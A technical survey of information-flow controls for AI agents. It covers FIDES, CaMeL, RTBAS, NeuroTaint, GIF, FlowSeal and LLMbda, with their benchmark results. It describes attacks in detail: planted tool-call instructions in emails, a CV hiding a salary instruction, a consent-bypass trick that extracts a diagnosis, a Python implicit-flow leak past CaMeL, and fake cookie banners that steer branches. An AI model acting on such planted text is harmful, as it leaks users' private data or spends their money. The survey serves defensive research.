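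An agent can complete some tasks using values it cannot see. Costa and colleagues describe a task in which the user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The channels' names and messages were hidden in variables, but the agent could still see how many messages each channel had returned, so it added Alice to the right channel without learning its name.

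### Two ways to look inside a variable

Sometimes the planner model needs the contents of a variable to decide what to do. FIDES gives it two tools for this.

The `inspect` tool copies the value into the context, which also takes on the value's label. If the agent inspects the stranger's email, the context becomes untrusted and the trusted-action rule blocks consequential actions from then on. The agent can still look things up and report to the user.

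The `query_llm` tool sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model. The planner model also specifies the answer's type, and the program stores the answer in a new variable. FIDES enforces the type with constrained decoding, in which software prevents the quarantined model from producing text that does not fit the required format.

CaMeL cannot plan for a request to do the jobs in Ana's email, but a FIDES planner can inspect the email and then work out what to do. If the program treats the email as untrusted, though, the rules will stop the agent from sharing a file or canceling an order unless the user approves.

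### Labels that record capacity

A quarantined model's answer comes from untrusted text, so under ordinary label rules the answer is untrusted too. But a single "yes" has no room for instructions. FIDES can therefore add a type to each label, based on how much information a value of that type can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit. A choice from a list of k options carries at most log₂ k bits, or three bits for a list of eight. Free text has no limit. A full label is a pair (ℓ, μ) of a security label ℓ and a type μ, and the program joins the two parts separately.

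A rule can use the type to make an exception. For example, it might allow the planner model to create a calendar entry after inspecting an answer labelled (untrusted, yes/no), but not after inspecting one labelled (untrusted, free text). This is a limited form of endorsement. The same idea can support limited declassification, since a yes/no answer about a secret document reveals at most one bit of information about it.

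As with CaMeL's typed answers, an attacker may still control the answer, so the safety of the exception depends on what the agent does after a yes. A one-bit answer is harmless if the question is whether an email mentions a meeting, but it can cost the user money if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

Capacity labels also do not reflect the number of answers. The join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label, although two answers carry two bits. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish more than a million cases, so a developer who wants to limit the total information released would also have to limit the number of questions.

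Some experimental evidence supports limiting capacity. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), one model read untrusted bug reports and passed short hints to another model that could change the code. With longer hints, the agent fixed more bugs, but attacks on it also succeeded more often.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Whether an agent has to look inside its variables depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data contains. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data, and let ⟦t⟧d be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data is d. Leaving aside calls to the model itself, t is data-independent if

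⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧d ≠ ∅

In other words, at least one sequence works in every case. If none does, the task is data-dependent, and the agent has to learn something from the data before choosing its actions. Three tasks adapted from the paper show the difference. In their traces, names starting with # are variables.

**Forwarding emails.** The user asks the agent to send the top three emails to Ana on Slack.

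```text
read_emails(number=3)                   -> #emails
send_message(to="Ana", message=#emails)
```

The same two calls work whatever the emails contain, so the planner model never has to read them. The decision to send the message is trusted even though the message itself is untrusted.

**Summarising emails.** The user wants Ana to receive a summary instead.

```text
read_emails(number=3)                   -> #emails
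query_llm("Summarise these", #emails)   -> #summary
send_message(to="Ana", message=#summary)
```

This task is still data-independent because the sequence of calls is fixed. It needs a model to read the text, and the quarantined model does this. As with CaMeL, a hostile email could still corrupt the summary.

**Creating a meeting if an email asks for one.** The right action now depends on the emails, so the task is data-dependent.

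```text
read_emails(number=3)                                  -> #emails
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #emails,
          type=yes/no)                                 -> #requested
inspect(#requested)                                    -> yes
query_llm("Extract the details", #emails, type=event)  -> #event
set_event(#event)
```

If the answer is no, the agent stops after the inspection. If it is yes, the context contains one untrusted bit when the planner model decides to create the event. The strict trusted-action rule would block the call, but a rule that exempts yes/no answers would allow it.

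The event's details never enter the planner model's context, but they come from the email. A hostile email could therefore add a false meeting or list the attacker as a participant. The exception for yes/no answers covers only the decision to create an event, so the developer needs a separate rule for the details and for who receives an invitation.

CaMeL could also handle this task, with a branch that creates the event if the answer is yes. FIDES has more of an advantage when the question for the quarantined model can't be predicted in advance. The planner can also give the quarantined model a list of possible jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or setting an out-of-office reply, and choose its next step based on the answer.

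### Attacks with and without the rules

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. They used an attack in which the planted text names the tools the agent should call. They compared FIDES with an undefended agent and with simple taint tracking, in which the program keeps one label for the whole context and hides nothing.

The undefended agent carried out 152 injections. With the rules on, neither the simple taint-tracking agent nor FIDES carried out any. With the rules off, FIDES still reduced the number to 21 by hiding text. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planner model from inspecting a hostile text and following its instructions.

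These figures exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly. In some, AgentDojo counted an attack as successful although the rules had blocked the tool call. In others, the attack only changed the wording of an answer or did something the rules allow, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. The zero therefore means that no attack did anything the rules were meant to forbid, although planted text still affected the agent in some cases.

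### Completed tasks

The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. Taint tracking and FIDES enforced their rules during these runs. The averages weight each environment equally.

| Environment | Data-independent tasks | Undefended, GPT-4o | Taint tracking, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 95% | 75% | 37% | 59% | 65% |
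| Travel | 90% | 70% | 73% | 41% | 68% |
| Banking | 56% | 99% | 38% | 53% | 56% |
| Slack | 57% | 93% | 20% | 48% | 54% |
| Average | 75% | 84% | 42% | 50% | 61% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than simple taint tracking on average. It completed more than twice as many Slack tasks, but it did much worse on travel tasks because many of them use tools that the rules allow even in an untrusted context, as long as no private data escapes. Simple taint tracking lost nothing on those tasks, while FIDES still had to do the extra work of handling variables.

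OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better than GPT-4o. With the rules off, FIDES completed an average of 61% of tasks with GPT-4o and 78% with o1, while the undefended agent averaged 84% with either model. Turning the rules on lowered FIDES's average by another 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. Using o1 therefore recovered most of the tasks lost to the complexity of the design, but not those lost to the rules.

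The column of data-independent tasks gives a rough ceiling for FIDES under these rules. Most of the other tasks require the agent to read untrusted text and then take a consequential action, which the rules forbid. A stronger model could close the gap between 61% and 75%, but going much further would require exceptions to the rules or help from the user. Kolluri and colleagues report a consistent result from a later test with GPT-5, in which FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 43.4% for simple taint tracking.

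*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulations of agent systems that varied in size, connections and tools. These design choices strongly affected how much label creep reduced the systems' usefulness, but none eliminated the problem. The paper concludes that such systems also need ways to relax labels deliberately.

The rules also affect how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under FIDES's label rules and 62.5% under the paper's own rules, which track where data came from. The test used AgentDojo's built-in agent, so the 33.2% is probably closer to the score for simple taint tracking than for FIDES with its variables.

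### Why tasks failed

Costa and colleagues examined the GPT-4o failures by hand and found that most were deliberate refusals. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the action. The same rules would have stopped an attacker who could edit the file.

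Other failures were the model's own mistakes. It mixed up variable names or made calls the task did not need. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent fetched a list of channels anyway, which made its context untrusted.

A few tasks succeeded for the wrong reasons. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but each transaction's description was hidden in a variable. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. AgentDojo counted the task as complete, and the agent had not broken any rules.

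Guessing probably raised some of the GPT-4o scores. Costa and colleagues also tested a version that could never look inside its variables. It should have been able to complete only about 21% of the tasks, but it completed 46% with GPT-4o. In some travel tasks, it picked the right hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1, it completed 20%, close to what the design should allow.

### What the tests left out

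AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. If an attack used the body of an email, for example, they treated every email body as untrusted. This gives a clear baseline, but the labels could not miss any of the attacks in the test, whereas the developer of a real assistant doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

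The labeling could raise or lower the number of completed tasks. Fields that the benchmark never attacks counted as trusted, even if an outsider could have written them, which made some tasks easier. But emails from known colleagues counted as untrusted, which made other tasks harder. In one office task, the agent could not return the right password-reset link because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

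A larger gap for privacy is that the program created variables only for untrusted data, not for secret data. In the Project X example, the clinic letter's limited readership would not have caused the tested version to hide it. The rules did check who could read an outgoing message, but for most ways of sending data, a call had to satisfy only one of the two basic rules, so the clinic appointment could still reach the manager. The results are evidence about planted instructions and don't show whether FIDES prevents an assistant from misjudging what to share.

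The tested version of the trusted-action rule also ignored the labels on arguments, so it checked whether the decision to make a payment was trusted but not where the account number came from. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill and an attacker had changed the account number on it, the rule would have allowed the payment. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule because each argument has its own label, but that rule would also block payments for genuine bills from outside sources.

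Finally, the tests did not use constrained decoding, because Costa and colleagues considered it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The tests therefore provide no evidence for the part of the design that limits the answer to yes or no in the meeting example.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a similar idea. They let a quarantined model pass numbers, yes/no answers and choices from fixed lists to the model that acts, but no free text. They also limited the length of lists, so that an attacker could not spell out a message one item at a time. They built three agents:

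| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed answers | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The meeting agent, the closest to a personal assistant, had access to the user's calendar and exchanged emails with another person to agree on a time. When that person asked for the full calendar, the undefended agent leaked private event details in 63% of the conversations. In the protected version, the quarantined model turned each reply into a list of time slots, and the agent that could see the calendar received only that list. Nearly everything the agent needed fit that format, so the protection did not reduce its performance.

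Bug reports lose much more when a program reduces them to categories and line numbers, which explains the drop from 68.3% to 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues also needed a lot of testing to find a format that worked for bugs. This suggests that typed answers suit an assistant's routine jobs better than open-ended jobs, where nobody knows in advance what the answer should look like. Typed answers also don't protect against lies in the right format, such as a false review that the quarantined model converts into a high score.

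Microsoft has since released an experimental version of FIDES for developers, which hides untrusted results by default. According to Microsoft's documentation, it labels all of the quarantined model's output as untrusted, even yes/no answers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* lists constrained decoding as future work.

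## Estimating which inputs shaped an output

CaMeL and FIDES limit label creep by keeping restricted text away from the planner model. Other designs let a model read everything, then estimate which inputs affected its output and give the output only those inputs' labels. If the clinic letter had no effect on a summary of Project X, the agent could send the summary to the manager even though the letter had been in the context.

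*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how to pass labels through a language model as still an open problem. How often an estimate is wrong matters for privacy, but what the program does with a wrong estimate matters more.

### Permissive propagation

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, check whether the model could have written much the same answer from less restricted documents. Their method has four steps:

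1. The model answers the request from all the documents.
2. The program tries a more permissive label and removes every document that this label does not cover. It then measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the remaining documents, and repeats this for other labels.
3. If the answer is still likely enough under one of these labels, the model answers the request again from the reduced set.
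4. The program discards the first answer and returns the second one with the more permissive label.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text unsurprising. For an answer y of n tokens, a request x and documents C, it is

PPL(y | x, C) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token. The program may reduce C to a smaller set C′ if

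PPL(y | x, C′) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Suppose the model gives each token of the Project X summary a probability of 0.8 with all the mail and 0.75 without the clinic letter. Perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.33, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used in their agent test. If the probability fell to 0.5, perplexity would rise to 2 and the label would have to stay as it was.

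The tests used Llama 2 models, which are old by late 2026. In one test, each question came with 14 invented records, each with its own label. With the smaller model, the method found exactly the right combinations of records for 86% of the questions, out of about 16,000 possible combinations. Asking the same model which records it had used worked less than 2% of the time. In 20 simulated agent conversations where the untrusted source was unnecessary, the method relaxed the label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. It did worse on news articles, relaxing 57% of the labels that could be relaxed with the smaller model. The results depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between the invented records and the news articles.

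In 23% of the news cases where the smaller model relaxed the label, the method wrongly dropped a source that the answer needed. Putting the new label on the first answer could have turned each of these mistakes into a leak, because the model had read the dropped source before writing. The model that writes the second answer never receives that source, so its answer may be incomplete, but it cannot repeat a sentence from the clinic letter or obey an instruction in the stranger's email.

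A wrong estimate therefore mainly makes the assistant less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this by adding distracting text that makes it impossible to relax the label. The method also needs extra model calls. It needs very few when there are only two labels, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of documents.

Costa and colleagues note that their framework could include this method, though they left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

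### What the choice of documents can reveal

The second answer comes from a reduced set of documents, but the program used the full set to decide how to reduce it. This can allow an implicit flow, in which someone learns a fact from whether an action happened rather than from its content.

Suppose the manager often asks the assistant whether the next milestone is safe. The program usually finds that the project reports are enough to answer the question, so the assistant replies. This week the clinic letter changes the answer, so the program cannot relax the label and blocks the reply. The manager sees no text from the letter but can guess from the blocked reply that something private affects the schedule.

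A single choice of label reveals little, but the information can add up over repeated queries, as it can with FIDES's yes/no answers. Garby and colleagues warn that an attacker can use control flow to leak data efficiently, so a guarantee that ignores such leaks may be weak.

If the recipient is known in advance, the program can avoid this leak by giving the model only the documents that person may read. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend skipping the search in such cases. For the Project X summary, this would be simpler and safer than estimating which documents shaped the output, because the user names the manager in the request. Permissive propagation is more useful when nobody yet knows where a text will go, as with an email that someone may later forward.

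### RTBAS

An agent makes many decisions in one task, so it needs an estimate at every step. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, divide the conversation history into labelled regions, such as a message or one field of an email. Before each output, the agent goes through these steps:

1. A component called a screener marks the regions that seem relevant to the next output.
2. The program joins the labels of those regions into one label, ℓ.
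3. It hides every region whose label is not ⊑ ℓ, and the model writes its tool calls from what is left.
4. If ℓ breaks the rule for a tool, the program asks the user before running the call.
5. The program labels the tool's result with the join of ℓ and the result's own label.

The researchers built two screeners. The first is a language model judge that reads the history and lists the relevant regions. The second uses attention scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributed to an output. After the agent writes a draft, a small open model calculates the scores for it, and a classifier turns them into a decision about each region. The team trained this classifier on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it reached 81% accuracy in testing. Because the main evaluation also used AgentDojo, the attention screener's results there may be somewhat inflated.

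With GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke its rules. Without attacks, the judge reduced the number of completed tasks by 10% and the attention screener by 7.4%. The drop was largest on Slack tasks, where the agent completed 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener, because many of these tasks require it to act on an untrusted web page. In this test, RTBAS skipped disallowed calls instead of asking a user. On the banking tasks, each screener roughly doubled the tokens and time the agent used.

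The team also wrote 37 privacy cases about payments, flights and shopping, in which the agent should ask before disclosing private data but not otherwise.

| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| RTBAS, judge | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

When the screener judges private data irrelevant, the program hides it from the agent, so a failure to ask would not silently disclose the data. The agent might instead fail to complete a task, such as booking a flight, because it cannot see the card number.

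For this reason, Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. This holds for the text that reaches the acting model, but the screener reads everything. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier, and a confidential letter from the bank warns that the supplier's account is fraudulent. A hostile email could cause the screener to classify the letter as irrelevant. The program would then hide both the letter and the email, label the context trusted, and make the payment. The label would not show that the email had influenced the payment.

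### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to reconstruct influence after the agent has finished. It searches the log of a run for paths from a source, such as an incoming email, to a sink, such as a tool that sends messages.

The method first looks for content from the sources in the outgoing text. During the run, it adds a unique code to each source, and afterwards it checks whether any of the codes appear in the outgoing text. It also compares the outgoing text with each whole source and with small pieces of it, looking for shared wording and similar meaning. Comparing meaning can catch a diagnosis that the model has paraphrased.

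If nothing matches, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the decision to act. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. For example, a hostile email might tell the agent to forward future mail to an outside address. If the forwarded mail contains none of that email's text, comparing content would miss the influence, but this second test may find it. Both the answer and its confidence score are the model's own estimates.

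The researchers wrote TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most misses involved repeated paraphrasing or information that had passed through memory. Most false alarms happened when the output was on the same subject as the source, or when the model could have produced the fact without the source.

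A version of FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms in the same test. This is weak evidence against FIDES as its designers described it, because the tested version flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, whereas a tracker that labels every output with everything the model has read should flag too much. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems scored almost the same.

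Errors do more harm in NeuroTaint than in RTBAS, because NeuroTaint neither hides data nor blocks calls. If it misses a flow, nobody notices the leak, and even a correct alarm comes after the agent has sent the message. NeuroTaint is better suited to finding weak points before release or investigating an incident. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged flows and removed all 16 false alarms, but the combined system then caught only 179 of the 200 real flows.

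### GIF

All-or-nothing labels don't distinguish a slight influence from a decisive one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, propose a way to measure this.

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow, considers what would happen if small random nudges changed the embeddings of one passage while the rest stayed fixed. If the model's probabilities for the next token barely move, the passage has little influence on that token. If they move a lot, it has more. The score is

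GIF = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τmᵢ)

where τ sets the size of the nudges and mᵢ is how strongly the probabilities respond to nudges in the i-th direction. The program works this out from the model's derivatives, so it doesn't have to try each nudge.

In the researchers' example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributed an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's criteria.

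Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the score understates the true information flow by at most an error that becomes negligible as the nudges shrink. The proof gives no comparable guarantee for large changes, such as replacing the clinic letter with a blank page, so the score does not bound what an output reveals about the letter's existence or contents.

Besides the proof, the working system relies on a faster approximation of the score, which ranks the input tokens, and on a language model, which reads the most influential passages and allows or refuses the action. Across the tests, the model did as well or nearly as well with these passages as with the full record, and often did better. On AgentDojo and another injection benchmark, showing only the top passage used 27% to 37% as many tokens as showing the full record.

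The ranking was better at finding attacks than privacy leaks. The researchers measured how well it separated harmful runs from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 highest-ranked tokens and averaging over six models, GIF scored 0.91 on AgentDojo but 0.75 on AgentDAM, a benchmark of private data in web tasks. Their own version of RTBAS's attention method scored 0.84 on AgentDojo and 0.57 on AgentDAM, little better than guessing, but this test left out the hiding step that RTBAS uses to limit the effect of mistakes.

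GIF needs access to a model's internals, which companies rarely provide. However, using a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse the runs of a model 200 times its size gave nearly the same detection results. This reduces the computation the method needs and makes it usable with closed models. It might also help an attacker, who could download the same small model and adjust a hostile email until the email's score was low.

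### Attacks aimed at the estimator

The main experiments on permissive propagation, RTBAS, NeuroTaint and GIF included no attacks written to mislead the estimator. RTBAS and GIF were tested against planted instructions from AgentDojo, but those were written to control the agent. NeuroTaint's scenarios include paraphrased and indirect attacks, but these were not adjusted in response to its results. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of filters.

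Estimates make agents more useful, but a label that depends only on an estimate gives a statistical guarantee, and an attacker can look for cases where it fails. Permissive propagation and RTBAS reduce this risk by withholding data estimated to be irrelevant. An attacker can still influence which data is withheld or make the agent less useful, but cannot get text into the output by making it seem irrelevant. NeuroTaint and GIF do not protect against this when their scores are wrong.

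Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, provide direct evidence that outsiders can mislead a model's judgement. They attacked a defence that instructs the agent to check identity and consent whenever someone requests private information. In one scenario, a man's ex-wife wants his mental health diagnosis from another person's agent. She shares a page with a blank section for that person's notes instead of asking for the diagnosis. The agent treats this as ordinary teamwork, so it fills in the diagnosis without starting the consent check. Three attacks of this kind extracted 44% to 76% of the private items, compared with 2% to 3% for the attacks the defence was built to stop.

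### Recording origins instead

The same researchers' defence, FlowSeal, relies less on the agent's judgement. It labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on where the record came from. Ordinary software intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent treats the call as sensitive. The software uses fixed rules to track the labels and classify the destination. If the rules cannot settle whether a rewritten text reveals a protected record, a separate model compares the two. That model is not given the conversation, so the ex-wife's talk of teamwork cannot influence it directly.

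FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. With live Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut leakage from one attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defence. The comparison is still an estimate. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show what would happen if an attacker got the agent to write outgoing text designed to fool the comparing model.

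*PACE* (2026) describes a design that records where values came from instead of estimating what influenced them. Before a tool call runs, the program freezes the call's arguments so that the agent can't change them during the check. It then matches each argument against a record of current values and their origins. An email's address and body can therefore have different origins, even though the model wrote them in the same output. The program also checks the call's effects against what the user's request permits and keeps a log that lets someone recheck the decision without rerunning the agent.

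This gives an attacker no influence score to manipulate, but the check covers only the paths the program has recorded. An address copied from the meeting notes is easy to match, but a fact the model has rephrased is likely to be harder. The design has a certified version, which checks the final call again before it runs, and a looser version, which can send some repaired calls without that check. All the experiments used the looser version, so they do not directly measure how useful an agent would be under the certified guarantee.

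## Leaks that the labels do not catch

An assistant can reveal private information without copying it. Suppose the user keeps a ready-made notice, "Please move my Thursday meeting", and the assistant sends it to the user's manager only if a clinic letter confirms an appointment that day. None of the notice's text comes from the letter, so its label allows the manager to read it. But a manager who knows the assistant sends the notice only for clinic appointments can infer from receiving it that the user has one on Thursday.

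Copying the letter into the message would be an explicit flow, in which private data ends up in an output. Sending the notice is an implicit flow, like the blocked reply about the milestone, because the choice of action reveals the data.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference means that secrets make no observable difference. If two mailboxes, d₁ and d₂, differ only in things the manager may not read, the manager cannot tell from the assistant's behaviour which one the assistant had. The notice violates noninterference because it lets the manager tell the two apart.

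Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property for their label-tracking loop, called explicit secrecy, which means that the agent does not copy secrets out. Take the exact actions the agent performed on d₁ and replay them on d₂. If g is the combined effect of those actions, explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means that an outside observer sees no difference between the two. The notice passes this test, because replaying the action on a mailbox without the clinic letter sends the same words. The test ignores whether the agent would have chosen that action there.

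Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. Under noninterference, an agent that had called a tool that might read secrets could no longer call any tool with effects that outsiders might see. For example, an assistant that had opened one private email could not then accept a meeting invitation. They therefore accept a weaker guarantee, as do TaintDroid and web browsers.

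### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL does track some implicit flows. If a program emails a stranger only when the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold, the interpreter applies the balance's label to the email and refuses to send it. Garby and colleagues found a way around this, using a program along these lines:

```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
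    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger", "rich!")
```

| | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp` after the first test | False, secret | True, public |
| What the second test does | Skips the change to `rich` | Sets `rich` to False |
| `rich` at the end | True, public | False, public |
| Email to the stranger | Sent | Not sent |

In both runs, `rich` reveals whether the balance is high, but its label is public. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, and when the balance is high, the leak depends on a change the program never makes. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

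The other gap is in the code that handles failures. When a CaMeL program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt, and CaMeL doesn't track the information that reaches that loop. If a policy blocks the program only when the balance exceeds 512, whether the program fails reveals one bit about the balance. Most information-flow systems tolerate one bit per run, but repeated attempts with different thresholds could reveal the whole balance. CaMeL censors the error messages that pass between attempts, but this gives no formal guarantee against the leak.

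Garby and colleagues also found that inserting untrusted data into a string template made the result trusted. The Project X program builds its prompt this way, so its summary could lose the record of who influenced it.

An attacker cannot exploit the first two gaps just by planting a program in an email, because CaMeL's planner model writes its code before reading any mail. The planner would have to write such a program by mistake, or the attacker would have to supply the request itself, as the links in SearchLeak and CoSnitch did.

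### How single bits add up

With n yes/no answers, someone can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. To find a whole number from 1 to 1,024, they first ask whether it is above 512, then halve the remaining range with each question. Ten answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

| Secret | Possibilities | Yes/no answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | 366 | 9 |
| Number from 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
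| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 14 |
| Six-digit login code | 1,000,000 | 20 |

According to *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), an attacker needs at least H/ℓ answers to learn a secret of H bits if each answer leaks ℓ bits on average. At 0.05 bits per answer, a ten-bit secret takes at least 200 answers. Even refusals can leak, because the difference between "I cannot provide that" and "I don't know" may show whether the model has the information.

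The same arithmetic applies to rules that let a planner model read yes/no answers about hidden data. Foerster and colleagues relaxed FIDES to allow this and acknowledged that repeated questions could eventually reveal everything, so they limited the agent to 70 calls per task and five uses of any one variable. Five answers distinguish only 32 possibilities, but an agent could fetch the same data again under a new variable name. If each answer took two calls, 70 calls would allow 35 answers, enough to distinguish about 34 billion possibilities.

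A developer could instead limit the total amount of information that answers may reveal. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a ledger that adds up how much each answer may reveal to a cloud model. A limit of 16 nats, or about 23 bits, kept much of the improvement in answering questions. But that is enough to identify one possibility among almost nine million, so the paper concludes that this limit is too loose to protect a short secret.

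An agent can leak a secret in pieces over several requests. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend examining outgoing requests together and limiting how many an agent can make in one session.

### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues propose a remedy called LLMbda, a small programming language for building agents. Every value, including the conversation with the model, carries a label, and every operation passes labels on. A program can copy a conversation, clear the copy and later return to the original, so developers can build a quarantined model from ordinary commands.

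LLMbda also labels the program's current position, and this label becomes secret inside any branch that depends on a secret. The interpreter stops the program if it would add to a public conversation from inside such a branch. The same rule would stop the bank program at `tmp = False`, so the stranger would get no email whether the balance was high or low.

To avoid CaMeL's retry problem, the team's test agent, Randori, practises on invented data. Its tools make no real changes during practice, and files contain only placeholder text. The planner model corrects its program during these practice runs, then writes a final version to run on the real data. But practice does not reveal label violations, so a program can pass every practice run and still fail on the real task.

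Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for every LLMbda program, including code that a model writes during a run. They used Lean, software that checks each step of a proof, and their proofs cover the same interpreter that runs the agent. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the theorem compares the probabilities of different outcomes.

The theorem is termination-insensitive, meaning that it does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. A program that a policy blocks counts as unfinished, so an observer may learn something from a message that never arrives. The paper limits the size of this leak. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the outcomes an observer could see with two different secrets. Then the statistical distance between them satisfies

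Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

where div is the probability that the program does not finish. If it always finishes, μ and ν are identical. If it fails 10% of the time with one secret and never with the other, the distance is at most 0.05. This limit covers one run, so someone who can restart the program may still collect a secret bit by bit.

Useful agents also sometimes need to treat untrusted data as trusted, such as when an agent uses a category from an untrusted email as the subject line of its reply. In LLMbda, the program must use a command called `endorse` to do this, so a reviewer can find every exception. The command affects only integrity, and another theorem shows that it cannot release secrets. It has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data selected.

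The guarantees still depend on developers labelling sources correctly and placing checks on the tools that matter. A planner model can also endorse too much. Randori, for example, endorses account numbers and payment amounts from files, and these values are not limited to a few bits.

### Results on AgentDojo's banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. The table shows the share of runs completed without an attack.

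| Model | Randori | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

With its label checks on, Randori performed about as well as CaMeL without policies and much better than CaMeL with policies. The margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, so the small differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies may be due to chance. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly, which probably explains part of its advantage over CaMeL with policies.

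Across the three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. CaMeL with its policies on stopped every attack in the runs that finished. AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit branches or retries, so the evidence that LLMbda closes those gaps comes from the proofs.

### Branch steering

Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches without learning any secret. Foerster and colleagues studied this in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. Such agents need plans with many branches because the planner model cannot know in advance what will be on the screen. The average plan had 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that did not run. The design, which builds on CaMeL, repeats three steps:

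1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screen.
2. **Verify.** Another quarantined model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible.
3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the matching branch and clicks where the vision model located the button.

This design kept 57% of a leading model's performance, but only with five attempts at each task. The test used 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent. With Claude as the vision model, the design completed 28% of them on the first attempt. The 57% figure counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, so someone would have to identify which attempt had succeeded.

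In branch steering, the attacker plants content that makes the agent follow a valid but harmful branch of its fixed plan. For example, most browsing plans include a step for closing cookie banners, so an attacker can put a fake banner inside an advertisement. The vision model identifies it as a cookie banner, the agent clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. If the next step is to enter the user's address, the agent could type it into that site.

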